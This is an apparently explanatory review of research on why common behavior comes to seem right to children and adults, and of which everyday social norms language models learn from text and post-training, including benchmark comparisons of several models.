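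The exception for preferences seems odd, since children of the same ages disapproved of Hibbles whose taste in music differed from their group's. This may be because musical taste set Hibbles apart from Glerks, so a Hibble who liked what Glerks like seemed less of a Hibble. Disliking a popular food doesn't make a child seem less a member of any group.

### When the group approves of something it does not do

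In most of these studies, participants learned what people do and had to guess what they approve of. Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, showed 44 Australian three-year-olds both what a group did and how it reacted to someone who acted differently. On video, four adults each took a toy out of a box by a slow method that included useless steps. A fifth adult then used a much quicker method. Some children saw the four smile and heard one of them say it was a great way to do it. Others saw the four frown and shake their heads, and heard one say, "No, that's not how you do it!" A third set saw the four keep neutral faces. Each child then had a turn with the box, and went through the same procedure with two more boxes.

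Children tried the group's method first on 97% of boxes when the four had approved of the quick method, 94% when they had disapproved and 82% when they had not reacted. These differences were not statistically significant, and the approval did not persuade children to use the quick method. In a control condition, children saw each method three times, to test whether they were just copying the one they had seen more often. They still tried the group's method first on 73% of boxes.

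Turner and colleagues conclude that what a group does outweighs how it reacts, at least when three-year-olds choose what to copy. But each condition had only 11 children, and they copied the group so often that its disapproval of the other method could hardly have increased their copying. The approving condition also involved little conflict between what the group did and how it reacted. The four adults said the quick method was great but never said anything was wrong with their own, so a child who believed them could use either method and be right.

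The experiment also measured only what the children did. They may have thought highly of the quick method and copied the group anyway, for any of the reasons children copy useless steps. A better test would ask them which method a puppet should use.

### Neighborhood X

Older children can adjust to what a group does without changing what they say is right. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Nelson Darling and Blake (2025) gave 99 Boston-area children aged nine to eleven a slideshow tour of an invented place called Neighborhood X. Half saw residents clean up graffiti, return dropped money and throw away their trash. The other half saw the same actors spray-paint a wall, pocket the money and litter.

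The children drew broad conclusions from these 11 scenes. Those who saw the unpleasant version thought about half the residents would do things like littering and only a minority would do things like recycling. The version they saw also affected what they expected of behavior the slideshow had not shown, such as helping an elderly neighbor with groceries.

Each child then divided 13 quarters with an anonymous child from Neighborhood X, having already done the same with a child from their own neighborhood. Psychologists call this a dictator game because the recipient has no say. Children gave a median of five quarters after the unpleasant tour and six after the pleasant one. The odds of giving fewer were about 3.4 times as high after the unpleasant tour, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 7.2. After the pleasant tour, children gave about as much as they had to the child from their own neighborhood,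 perhaps because most were already giving away nearly half.

The researchers also asked the children before and after the tour how acceptable acts such as littering and recycling were, and their answers did not change. The children had apparently adjusted their conduct to a descriptive norm without endorsing it. However, their answers were so uniformly virtuous that the researchers had to reduce a five-point scale to two categories, which could have hidden a small change. The questions were also about these acts in general, so a child might have thought it acceptable to keep more of the money *in Neighborhood X* and still have given the same answers.

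It is also uncertain whether the children were following a norm when they gave less. They may have wanted to punish a child they expected to be unkind, or felt they had little in common with people in such a neighborhood. Sadness is a less likely explanation. The unpleasant tour lowered children's mood, but mood no longer reliably predicted how much they gave once the researchers accounted for what the children thought of the residents. The tour also did not seem to make children less helpful in general. At the end, they could encode words for the researchers for as long as they liked, and the number they encoded was related to what they thought of their own neighbors, not to which version of Neighborhood X they had seen.

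## Why does common behavior come to seem right?

In most of the experiments, learning that a behavior was common changed people's judgments of it at least a little, though the tour of Neighborhood X did not change what children called acceptable. Some of this is ordinary inference from evidence, since a group is unlikely to forbid what most of its members do. But that does not explain why a child would think it bad for a Hibble to enjoy Glerk music. Researchers have proposed four main explanations: people explain habits in a biased way, their idea of what is normal combines what is common with what is good, they assume that common things have a purpose, or they have mental mechanisms for learning norms.

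### Roses on Valentine's Day

According to *Why Do People Tend to Infer "Ought" From "Is"?* (Tworek and Cimpian, 2016), the custom of giving roses on Valentine's Day has more to do with trade than with beauty. As the holiday became popular, businesses needed a flower that they could import in bulk from countries with milder weather in February. Many people would say instead that lovers give roses because roses are beautiful. They miss the role of trade because people explain everyday facts with whatever comes to mind first, which for roses is how they look and smell rather than who sells them or where they grow. This tendency to explain things by their own nature, and to neglect their history and circumstances, is called the *inherence bias*.

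The bias could make a habit seem necessary, and therefore good. If people think lovers give roses because roses are beautiful, they find it hard to imagine lovers giving anything else. But the commercial history of the custom suggests that lovers could easily have ended up with a different gift. People ought to remember that tulips are beautiful too, though Tworek and Cimpian argue that people seldom think of such alternatives when they explain something quickly.

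They tested the idea in five studies with 629 adults and children. In the first, 122 American adults read six passages about common habits, written like press releases. One reported that 94% of Americans eat pizza, and participants rated on a nine-point scale whether so many Americans *should* eat it. Participants also rated how much they agreed with explanations of other customs, such as that toothpaste contains mint because the tingle makes teeth feel clean. People who agreed more with these explanations also tended to approve more of the common habits. The correlation was .30, so differences in one measure accounted for about 9% of the differences in the other. It remained after the researchers controlled for education, intelligence, political views and belief in a just world.

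A tendency to agree with any statement could have produced this correlation, so the second study asked 112 adults about both typical behaviors, such as giving roses on Valentine's Day, and atypical ones, such as giving sweaters. Participants with a stronger inherence bias approved more of the typical behaviors but not of the atypical ones. The effect was small. People with a fairly strong bias (one standard deviation above the average) rated typical behaviors about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale than people with a fairly weak one. A preregistered repeat with 168 people found the same pattern, but a further study did not. In that study, the typical and atypical behaviors differed less in how common they were.

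The third study found a correlation of .45 in 80 children aged four to seven, who judged facts such as money being green. However, the measure of bias included a question about whether it would be "okay" to stop putting candles on birthday cakes if everyone agreed to, which is nearly a question about rules. The correlation remained when Tworek and Cimpian used only the children's ratings of explanations to measure bias.

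The last two studies changed people's explanations and measured the effect. Half of 267 adults filled in a mock questionnaire that made blunt historical claims, such as that paper, money and books are rectangular only by accident. The other half read similar facts without explanations. The first group then approved slightly less of habits such as eating pizza, averaging 5.45 on the nine-point scale against 5.78 for the second group. But Tworek and Cimpian note that the questionnaire also makes people trust their first thoughts less, so it may have lowered approval by making participants more careful in general.

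The best evidence comes from the fifth study, in which 48 children aged four to seven heard explanations of six familiar facts. Three explanations appealed to the nature of the thing and three to history. For example, a child might hear that brides wear white because white is really bright, or because an important queen wore it and everyone copied her. On a scale from 0 to 1, children's scores for thinking that things were as they should be averaged .74 after explanations from nature and .66 after explanations from history. After historical explanations, children were also more likely to say that people could change the custom. This partly accounted for the lower scores, as the theory predicts.

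The main objection to the theory is that this effect is small. Even after hearing about the queen, children mostly thought that things were as they should be. Either biased explanation is only a small part of why they thought so, or they still privately believed that white suits brides. People can also be right to approve of a custom because of the nature of the things involved. If mint really does make teeth feel clean, that is a reason to put it in toothpaste. When people are wrong to approve for this kind of reason, it is often because their explanation is false.

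### A normal amount of television

The word "normal" can mean common or acceptable. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality* (2017), argue that people have a single idea of the normal that combines what is average with what is ideal, and are not merely confusing two meanings. They asked 92 adults about 20 quantities. About a third guessed the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount and a third gave the normal amount.

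| | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Lies told in a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Students who cheat on an exam | 34.6% | 3.5% | 16.0% |
| Minutes a doctor runs late | 17.8 | 4.0 | 18.5 |

For 14 of the 20 quantities, the amount people called normal fell between the average and the ideal. For example, the average person watches more television than people consider normal. The six exceptions included lateness in doctors, and three of the six recurred when the researchers repeated the study with more people. Something besides the average and the ideal must therefore affect what people call normal.

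The same mixture affected what people considered a good example of a kind. Among six descriptions of grandmothers, participants rated one who loves her grandchildren but is occasionally grumpy as the most average, but they considered a sweeter one, who tells stories and knits, a better example of a grandmother.

To see how people learn what is normal, Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool called a "stagnar". They showed 302 adults 100 stagnars for a second each, with a letter grade for how good each one was for hunting. Some people saw mostly short stagnars and others mostly long ones, and the researchers chose the best length at random for each person. Participants then adjusted a slider to show either a normal stagnar or an average one. Both the usual length and the best length influenced what they called normal. Answers about the average moved slightly away from the best length, so the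 grades had not just distorted people's memory of how long most stagnars were.

A child who hears that a group eats orange berries learns that this is normal for them, and calling something normal partly means approving of it. This would explain why children can infer what a group's members should do from what the group does, without a separate argument. Bear and Knobe suggest that people may get better at separating the average from the ideal as they grow up, which would explain why children condemn nonconformists more than adults do.

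These experiments show that learning what is good changes what people call normal. Bear and Knobe acknowledge that they did not test the reverse, whether learning what is common changes what people call good. A tool being good for hunting is also very different from an act being morally right. And participants who had to show an average stagnar disregarded the grades, so adults can tell the average from the ideal when a question requires it. They may even store the two separately and combine them only when asked what is normal. Bear and Knobe think this unlikely, because people use words such as "normal" and "weird" all the time, but they acknowledge that their results do not rule it out.

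### What stripes are for

People treat only some common features as standards. A dog that never barks seems to have something wrong with it, but a dog without a collar does not, no matter how many dogs wear collars. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo (2022), in *How “is” shapes “ought” for folk-biological concepts*, propose that this depends on whether people think the feature has a purpose. Someone who learns that most zebras have stripes may wonder why, and conclude that stripes help zebras hide from predators. By that reasoning, a zebra without stripes would be worse at hiding, so in a sense it should have them.

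Most adults deny that noses exist to hold up glasses, even though noses do hold them up. In Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo's account, a purpose explains a feature only if serving that purpose helped bring the feature about through a process that works in a predictable way. People can easily assume such a process for animals because they believe in either a creator or natural selection, which many wrongly think aims at improvement.

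Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo tested this in four studies with 591 participants. Making a feature more common among animals led people to explain it by its purpose more often, and people who gave such explanations were more likely to say the animals should have it. People were less likely to offer a purpose when the feature had become common for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. The researchers then supplied or withheld the purpose themselves, which also changed people's judgments of what the animals should be like. This shows that the explanations caused some of the difference in judgments.

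For human customs too, purpose gives people a better reason to approve than frequency does. Tworek and Cimpian quote Chief Justice John Roberts's dissent from the US Supreme Court's 2015 decision recognizing a right to same-sex marriage. He noted that marriage between men and women had existed for millennia, among peoples as different as the Aztecs and the Han Chinese. He may have been inferring what is right from what is typical, but Tworek and Cimpian point out that he may instead have meant that such a long-lasting institution has proved its worth. This second argument is about purpose. It needs evidence that the institution lasted because of the disputed feature and that it lasted by doing good, since slavery also lasted for millennia.

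However, the theory best explains a mild kind of "ought". A zebra without stripes is unlucky, but nobody would blame it, and Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo say that the standard depends on a goal such as camouflage. This fits children who think an odd Hibble is faulty, but not children who think it has misbehaved. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo do cite a 2021 study by Lewry and colleagues in which people sometimes thought of humans as having the function of reproducing and judged those who chose not to as immoral. The theory also explains little about habits with no obvious purpose, such as a taste in music or the way a stranger pushes a snail shell.

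### Are people born to learn norms?

Explaining facts and sorting things into kinds are abilities that people use for much besides norms. Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, a chapter that first appeared in 2006, argue that people also have innate mechanisms for norms in particular. Their model has two parts:

1. The *acquisition mechanism* detects signs that the local group has a norm, infers what the norm requires and passes this on. It starts working early in childhood, and people cannot switch it off.
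2. The *execution mechanism* stores the norm, makes the person want to follow it for its own sake, detects violations and makes the person want to punish them.

The model could explain why common behavior seems right if repetition alone could trigger the acquisition mechanism. A child who mistook a common behavior for a norm would then automatically endorse it, because every stored norm comes with a motive to obey and enforce it. But Sripada and Stich leave open which signs trigger the mechanism. They doubt that punishment is necessary, since children learn some norms without seeing anyone break them. They also cite a study of children in Kenya and in Poughkeepsie, New York, who frequently heard explicit instructions, commands and threats while learning the rules.

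The case for innateness begins with the fact that every known society has norms, and that children learn the local ones early. In a study of 15 small-scale societies, much of the variation in how adults cooperated and shared was already present in children by the age of nine. Adults tell children what the rules are, but children get angry with people who break them even though adults seldom teach them to.

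Adults punish rule-breakers even when they gain nothing by it, as Fehr and Gächter found in a 2002 experiment that Sripada and Stich describe. They gave 240 people 20 units of money each and put them in groups of four. Each player could keep the money or invest it, and every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four. If everyone invested everything, each player got 32 units, but a player who kept everything while the others invested everything got 44. After each round, players could pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. The groups then changed and players were anonymous, so punishers would not benefit if a free rider reformed. Still, 84% of players punished someone at least once.

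Heyes accepts that norms are universal and important, and that children learn them early, but denies that this makes the mechanisms innate. Reading is also important in many societies, but writing is too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for reading. Societies that face the same problems of cooperation may also have found similar solutions independently. Defenders of an innate mechanism would have to show that children know more about norms than they could have learned, as linguists have argued about grammar. Heyes thinks children have plenty of chances to learn, because adults reveal their attitudes in casual remarks and emotional reactions even when they are not teaching.

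Heyes is also skeptical of the evidence from punishment in laboratory games, where the experimenter is always watching. Outside the laboratory, people in Western countries seldom accept a loss to punish an offense against someone else when nobody is looking. This objection is weaker against Fehr and Gächter's experiment, because its players had themselves lost money to the free riders. Heyes accepts that people can want to punish for its own sake, but argues that other animals can too, so this motive need not come from mechanisms that only humans have.

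Heyes argues that a mechanism for learning what is required should not respond so strongly to what is merely common. If people had such a mechanism, the frequency of a behavior might still mislead very young children, or adults who have to answer quickly. But frequency influences people's considered judgments throughout their lives.

A defender of innate mechanisms could reply that seeing a rule where none existed once did little harm. An ancestor who followed a nonexistent rule might have wasted a few minutes, while one who broke a real rule risked being driven out of the group. Natural selection would then have favored people who sometimes saw rules that did not exist. Heyes calls this reply a fudge unless its defenders specify the conditions in which such mistakes did little harm, and show that people make the same mistakes in similar conditions now. She also considers the reply that an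 innate tendency to copy the majority influences how people learn norms. Since that tendency is supposed to affect all social learning, she regards this reply as a retreat from the claim that people have mechanisms dedicated to norms.

Her demand for a prediction is fair, but the false-alarm reply does yield one, which is that people should see nonexistent rules more often where breaking a real one would have worse consequences. Finding this pattern would not show that the mechanism is innate, because a child born without it would also learn to be cautious from a few scoldings. The reply also explains obedience better than it explains condemnation, since the fear of being driven out gives nobody a reason to think badly of a Hibble who acts differently from the others.

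Heyes's argument is also weaker than it seems, because a mechanism specialized for one thing can respond to another. A smoke alarm is meant to detect fires, but it responds to smoke, so burnt toast also sets it off. Common behavior is some evidence of a norm, so a mechanism specialized for norms might well use it, and Sripada and Stich do not rule this out. Children's disapproval of animals that behave unlike others of their kind is harder for Sripada and Stich to explain, because they would have to say that the mechanism misfires there as well.

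Heyes's alternative starts with the same two processes she uses to explain children's protests, a liking for the familiar and learning from rewards. She cites brain studies in which people rated things such as faces or music and then learned what others thought. Finding that others agreed activated the brain's reward system, as food and money do. In her account, children later learn through conversation to think about what other people expect and to reason about rules. Heyes compares this to learning to read, and calls such a culturally learned way of thinking a *cognitive gadget*. She notes that children use more words such as "must" and "should" when their parents do, and that the quality of teenagers' conversations about moral questions predicts how their moral reasoning develops. These correlations fit her account, but genes that parents share with their children could also help explain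 them.

Familiarity does not explain all the evidence about adults. In the experiments by Deutchman and colleagues, participants thought better of a behavior when the percentage of people doing it was high, although the behavior was no more familiar to them than when the percentage was low. Heyes could attribute this to what adults have learned about other people's expectations, but then her account would rely mostly on its culturally learned part. Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023), who study normative protest, agree with many of her criticisms of innate norm psychology but do not think they justify an alternative as sparse as hers.

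### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of these explanations could be true together. People might decide that a custom has a natural cause or a useful purpose, therefore see it as normal, and approve of it because it is normal. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo's model includes something like this. In that model, the purposes people see in an animal's feature affect both their idea of a typical animal and their judgment of what the animal should be like.

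In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, her reply to commentators, Heyes writes that she, too, is very open to a blended idea of the normal and would expect to find it in other animals. Culture would then teach people to distinguish the common from the required. On this view, the puzzle is how people learn this distinction, not why they mix the two up. The clearest conflict is between Heyes on one side and Sripada and Stich on the other, over whether natural selection produced mechanisms specifically for norms.

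Explanations from nature and from purpose can lead to opposite predictions, even though people may use both. Suppose participants read that roses became the custom because sellers could get enough of them in February. This explanation is historical, so Tworek and Cimpian would expect it to make the custom seem less necessary and less good. But it also makes roses seem well suited to their purpose, and if purposes create standards, people should approve of roses more. The study with the brides could not distinguish these possibilities because the story about the queen gave white dresses neither a natural cause nor a purpose.

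Researchers could test the blended idea of the normal by giving the stagnar task to young children. If children have not yet learned to separate the average from the ideal, the grades should pull their estimates of the average toward the best length, which did not happen with adults. Researchers could also tell people that a behavior has become more common, then ask how normal and how good it is. If common behavior seems good because it seems normal, people whose idea of the normal did not change should not approve of the behavior any more than before.

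The dispute over innateness is harder to settle, because both sides expect children to learn local norms and enforce them early. Heyes proposes rewarding children for copying people they would not usually copy, such as other young children, members of another group, or someone who handles an object carelessly. Children should learn to do this easily if they copy by general learning, but find it difficult or impossible if they copy because of an inherited drive to act like their own group. Easy learning would count against a rigid drive, but not against an innate preference that experience can override.

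## Which norms do language models pick up from text?

Language models are useful to compare with children because they learn about norms only from text and post-training, without inherited mechanisms for norms or parents who scold them.

### What text offers a norm learner

Writers leave many kinds of evidence about norms. They state rules ("No food in the library"), praise and blame people, give advice, and tell stories in which someone suffers for breaking a rule. An expression of guilt can point to a rule even when the writer doesn't mention one. *AI for identifying social norm violation* used such emotions to detect violations automatically. Writers also describe what people do.

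Much of this evidence concerns behavior that somebody objected to or worried about. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-known collection of everyday rules drawn from an online confessions forum, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the advice column Dear Abby, and short stories about everyday life. Of these sources, only the stories are likely to include much unremarkable behavior.

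In 2013, the computer scientists Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme argued that how often people write about something does not reliably match how often it happens, a mismatch they called *reporting bias*. Writers mention what is unusual and leave out what readers can take for granted.

Suppose the people in an office wash 9,500 of every 10,000 cups and leave the other 500 dirty. If they write about one in every thousand washed cups and one in every ten dirty cups, they will mention about 10 washed cups and 50 dirty ones. A learner that estimated how often people wash cups from these mentions alone would conclude that they leave more than 80% of cups dirty.

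The same notes are much better evidence of what people approve of, because someone who writes about a dirty cup is usually complaining. Text can therefore teach an injunctive norm while misrepresenting the descriptive one. But it teaches the injunctive norm this way only if people break it often enough for someone to complain. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, point out that people rarely state prohibitions such as the one against using a stranger's toothbrush.

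### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

Despite these gaps, models learn a lot about everyday norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested them on 555 scenarios, each pairing one of 37 behaviors, such as laughing, with one of 15 situations, such as a job interview. In 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked each model five times to estimate the average American rating and took the mean of its answers. They compared how far the model's estimates were from the human averages with how far each participant's ratings were.

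| Model | Average error, in points | People it outpredicted, of 555 | People it outpredicted with rounded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 555 | 553 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 552 | 548 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 550 | 543 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 544 | 533 |

The last column gives the fairer comparison, since people could answer only in whole numbers. The models' estimates accounted for 82% to 91% of the variation in the human averages.

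However, the people gave their own ratings, while the models estimated the average. A woman who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus would count as a poor predictor even if she knew that most people disagree. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* deals with this problem by asking 320 people for estimates as well, and the six models in that study still did better than most of them.

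A model may have an advantage here because it learns from so many people. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* assumes that models aggregate opinion, and so are more likely to accept a statement the more often people endorse it in the training text. This would explain how a model can come closer to the average rating than almost any of the people who gave the ratings. The models' success is weak evidence about how children learn norms, because no child hears from so many people.

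When one model rated a scenario too high or too low, the others usually erred in the same direction, and their errors had correlations between .29 and .60. Some of this correlation would arise anyway, because the researchers compared every model with the same slightly noisy human averages, but that noise seems too small to explain most of it.

All four models overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies, with estimates between 6.1 and 7.5 against a human average of 4.6. Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films often show such kisses but seldom show them annoying other people in the audience. All four also rated mumbling at the movies too low, perhaps because "mumble" is usually a criticism, even though mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a theater. Three of the four underrated reading in church, which participants may have taken to mean reading from a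 hymnal. This is weaker evidence that the models don't know the norm, because they may have interpreted the question differently.

The prompt asked how Americans would rate a behavior, so an accurate answer is evidence that the model can detect a norm, but not that it would recommend the behavior or object to a violation. Even the evidence of detection is limited, because people may give a behavior a low rating when no rule forbids it. They would presumably give a low rating to doing a jigsaw puzzle at a job interview, for example, because it is absurd.

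Researchers have to ask a model to judge behavior to find out which norms the model itself applies. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, 21 models read about people who had helped someone or refused to, and labeled each person good or bad. All but one approved of helping someone with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing. This agreement is unsurprising because the norm is among the most widely praised.

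### Other societies and other groups

A model that predicts American norms well may still predict those of other societies poorly. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with survey ratings from 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated 15 behaviors in each of 10 situations. The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half and often misjudged which societies were stricter. The correlation between estimated and surveyed ratings across societies averaged between .23 and .33, depending on the model.

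The models did best on behavior that people like to talk about. GPT-5's correlation was .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but only .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. All four models also did better on scenarios where more survey participants named vulgarity as the likely objection. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write about such differences more explicitly. Reporting bias would have this effect, since guidebook writers may warn couples not to kiss in public but are unlikely to explain where people read newspapers. However, the study covered only 15 behaviors, so kissing, flirting and swearing could account for much of the pattern.

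Asking the models in the local language helped only modestly. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a good test because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States.

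The survey samples were not representative, and on average 70% of participants were students. This probably explains little of the models' failure, because GPT-5 did hardly any better when the researchers asked it specifically about students.

The newest models in this study, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. But newer models have not always done better at this task. GPT-5 had a larger average error than GPT-4.5 on American norms, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5 across societies, although it ran without the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5 used.

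Norms also vary within a society. Galarnyk and colleagues asked 11 models from 2023 and 2024 how many people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb, and compared their answers with those of 100 Americans. Every model's answers were closest to those of people under 40, and eight models came closest to people who earned between $75,000 and $100,000. The researchers conclude that models match younger and wealthier adults best, but the other three models, including GPT-4o, came closest to people who earned less than $30,000.

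With 100 participants, some of these groups must have been small. The form of the prompt also made a large difference. On rules from the confessions forum, one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was off by an average of 0.77 steps on a five-step scale when the prompt only listed the options, and by 2.56 steps when it also described them. The study suggests that models match some groups better than others, but it is much less clear which groups those are.

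### Which mug?

Physical tasks involve many norms that people seldom write down. Abrams and colleagues built a test called SNIC around ambiguous requests. In one scene, a cook asks a helper for "the mug", and the helper is standing next to one clean mug and two dirty ones. The cook presumably wants the clean mug, since people cook with clean things. Someone washing up would want a dirty one. In other scenes two norms conflict, as when there are both dirty dishes and a hazard to clear up. The researchers generated 9,000 scenes from 51 they had tested on people.

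The 12 models, most of them small, picked the intended object 44% of the time on average, and 71% when the prompt also listed the norms. GPT-4.1, the most accurate model, went from 60% to 99.6%. Abrams and colleagues conclude that models have a poor grasp of implicit norms but can follow them when they are stated.

Another possible explanation is that the list of norms helped mainly by indicating which answer the researchers had in mind, since many of the requests had no clear answer. The researchers kept only scenes in which the intended object received the most votes or tied for the most. Even so, people chose that object alone in just half of their answers, and chose it together with other objects in about another third. When norms conflicted, they chose it alone only a third of the time.

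GPT-4.1 had probably learned from its training text that people serve drinks in clean mugs, but did not apply the norm to the request until the prompt mentioned it. If so, this would cause the same trouble in a household robot as not knowing the norm, but more text about clean mugs would not help. In *NormGym*, by contrast, the hidden rules were arbitrary, so the models could not have known them from text.

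### Who steps in when someone breaks a norm

Knowing a norm includes knowing how people will respond when someone violates it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* describes 450 violations, such as a coworker taking credit for someone else's work. The researchers asked 871 Americans how strangers, acquaintances, and the offender's close friends and family would react, and how they should. Respondents expected strangers to do nothing 60% of the time, acquaintances 38%, and close friends and family 22%. They expected direct confrontation mostly from friends and family.

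Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted more gossip and more confrontation than people did. The smaller open models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by as much as 66%. The models also rarely predicted that friends and relatives would feel ashamed or guilty about what someone close to them had done, though people often expected this.

When the question changed from what observers *would* do to what they *should* do, the models' answers shifted from gossip to open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. For friends, family and acquaintances, the models were also less accurate about "should" than about "would". The researchers infer that models are better at learning what people do than what people expect of each other. Models did predict Americans' ratings of laughing and kissing well. The difference may be that people write down many opinions about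 how others behave, and probably far fewer about what a bystander should do next.

Reporting bias could also explain why the models expect so much punishment. People are more likely to tell a story about a man who cut in line if somebody shouted at him than if everyone just sighed. The researchers suggest that training text contains too much outrage and too little everyday restraint, and that post-training may reward a model for condemning bad behavior decisively. They tested only models that had been through post-training, so they could not tell these causes apart.

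People in this study reported how they expected others to react, and people tend to overestimate how harsh others' reactions will be. The models' answers may therefore differ more from people's actual reactions than from the survey answers.

### "Should", "have to" and "need to"

Models also learn ways of expressing obligation from text. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) counted uses of seven such expressions, including "should", "must" and "have to", in comparable texts by people and by models. People used them more often than models did in every kind of writing.

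| Kind of writing | People, per 10,000 words | Models, per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Narratives based on news articles | 13.5 | 9.9 |
| Answers to questions | 29.2 | 21.8 |
| Fiction | 25.7 | 7.6 |
| Student essays | 52.9 | 25.3 |

In the narratives and answers, people wrote "have to" about three times as often as the models and "should" about a third more often, but the models used "must" and "need to" slightly more. The models used "need to" more than people did when answering questions, but in essays GPT-4o used it 0.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 7.7 times for students.

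Hart and colleagues think the models picked up the formal English that makes up much of their training text, which uses phrases like "patrons must" in notices rather than the "you have to" that people say to friends. Post-training may also have taught the models to sound measured. The researchers found the same shortage in personal advice from 11 models by different developers. They take this as support for their explanation, since the developers trained their models separately on similar text. But the developers also use similar post-training methods, so the finding doesn't show which explanation is right.

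These counts are weak evidence of which norms a model has learned. "That isn't fair to your roommate" conveys an obligation without using any of the seven expressions, and "must" often marks a guess, as in "she must be tired". Word choice matters more for its effect on people who take a model's advice. Hart and colleagues cite an experiment by Kuang and Bicchieri in which telling people what they should do changed their view of a norm more than telling them what others do. Words like "should" in a prompt can also sway a model's judgments.

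### Pretraining or post-training?

None of these studies of everyday norms compared the same model before and after post-training, so they cannot show at which stage a model acquired a norm or a bias. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) made this comparison for games in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They used 120 pairs of open models, each pairing a *base model*, which had only been pretrained, with its post-trained version. They tested how well each model predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games, such as bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma.

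The base model predicted people better than the post-trained model in 213 of 235 usable comparisons, but the post-trained model did better in 57 of 71 games that people played only once. In bargaining, too, post-trained models were ahead 61 to 32 in the first round, but base models were ahead 82 to 4 from the second round on. Post-training therefore made predictions better in some settings and worse in others.

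Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training shifts a model's predictions toward behavior that people approve of. Over several rounds, players bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, and the people who judge a model's answers seldom reward that. The mathematics of a standard method of post-training shows how this could happen. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the base model gives to a response x, r(x) the reward for that response, and β a setting that limits how far training can move the model. Training would ideally end with these probabilities:

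π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

Suppose a base model is finishing a story about a tired office worker. It gives a probability of 60% to an ending in which she leaves her cup in the sink and 40% to one in which she washes it. If the judges like the second ending enough to make its factor e^(r(x)/β) four times that of the first, the odds become 60 to 160, and the probability that she washes the cup rises to 73%. The model's stories now make washing up look more common, although training added no evidence about what people do in offices. This is the reverse of the mistake that children make about Hibbles, because here what people approve of is mistaken for what they do.

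The results of the one-shot games fit this argument less well than they seem to. In these games, post-trained models came closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Shapira and colleagues treat this as a move toward the normative. But in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players betray each other at equilibrium, and judges are unlikely to reward that as fair or cooperative. The post-trained models may have done well because these games are standard textbook examples, as the researchers also suggest.

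Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Suh and colleagues, which found that post-trained models were much worse than base models at predicting people's opinions when neither had extra training for the task. Predicting opinions differs from predicting what a group approves of, but the two are similar enough to make the comparison worth repeating with norms.

Researchers could investigate why a language model expects strangers to confront each other too often by giving the 450 violations from *Beyond Right and Wrong* to the base and post-trained versions of an open model. If the base model already has this bias, the bias probably comes from the text. If only the post-trained version has it, it comes from post-training.

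## Do language models keep what is common apart from what is right?

A language model can confuse what is common with what is right in two ways. It may describe people as better behaved than they are, as post-trained models seem to do when they predict moves in repeated games. It may also conclude that people should do something because most of them do it, as children did when they disapproved of Hibbles who differed from their group. Researchers have a fair amount of evidence about the first mistake but very little about the second.

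### Reporting a brother

The simplest test is to ask a model both what is right and what is common in the same case. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) did this with stories about someone who witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud. The crimes ranged from padding an expense claim by $20 to beating someone badly enough to hospitalize them, and the offender was a stranger, acquaintance, friend or relative of the witness. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to answer yes or no to three questions, each in a separate prompt: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

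On average, the models said reporting was right more than 90% of the time, but that people do it only about half the time. When the offender was a friend or relative, they expected much less reporting but hardly changed their view of what was right. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini said it is right to report a best friend for burglary, but that people don't, because they feel loyal. When asked what they would do themselves, the models again chose to report more than 90% of the time.

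The models can therefore tell the two questions apart when the wording makes clear which one is meant. A person can expect most people to protect a brother and still think they should report him, so the gap between the models' predictions and their own decisions is not necessarily an inconsistency, as the paper calls it. The third question also probably does not measure a decision, since a model has no brother and a one-word answer does not commit it to any action.

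The study provides less evidence that the models were right about what people do. The models' predictions correlated closely with the answers of four people who read 80 of the cases. But according to the paper, these people judged whether each crime *should* be reported, so the study compared predictions of what people do with judgments of what they should do.

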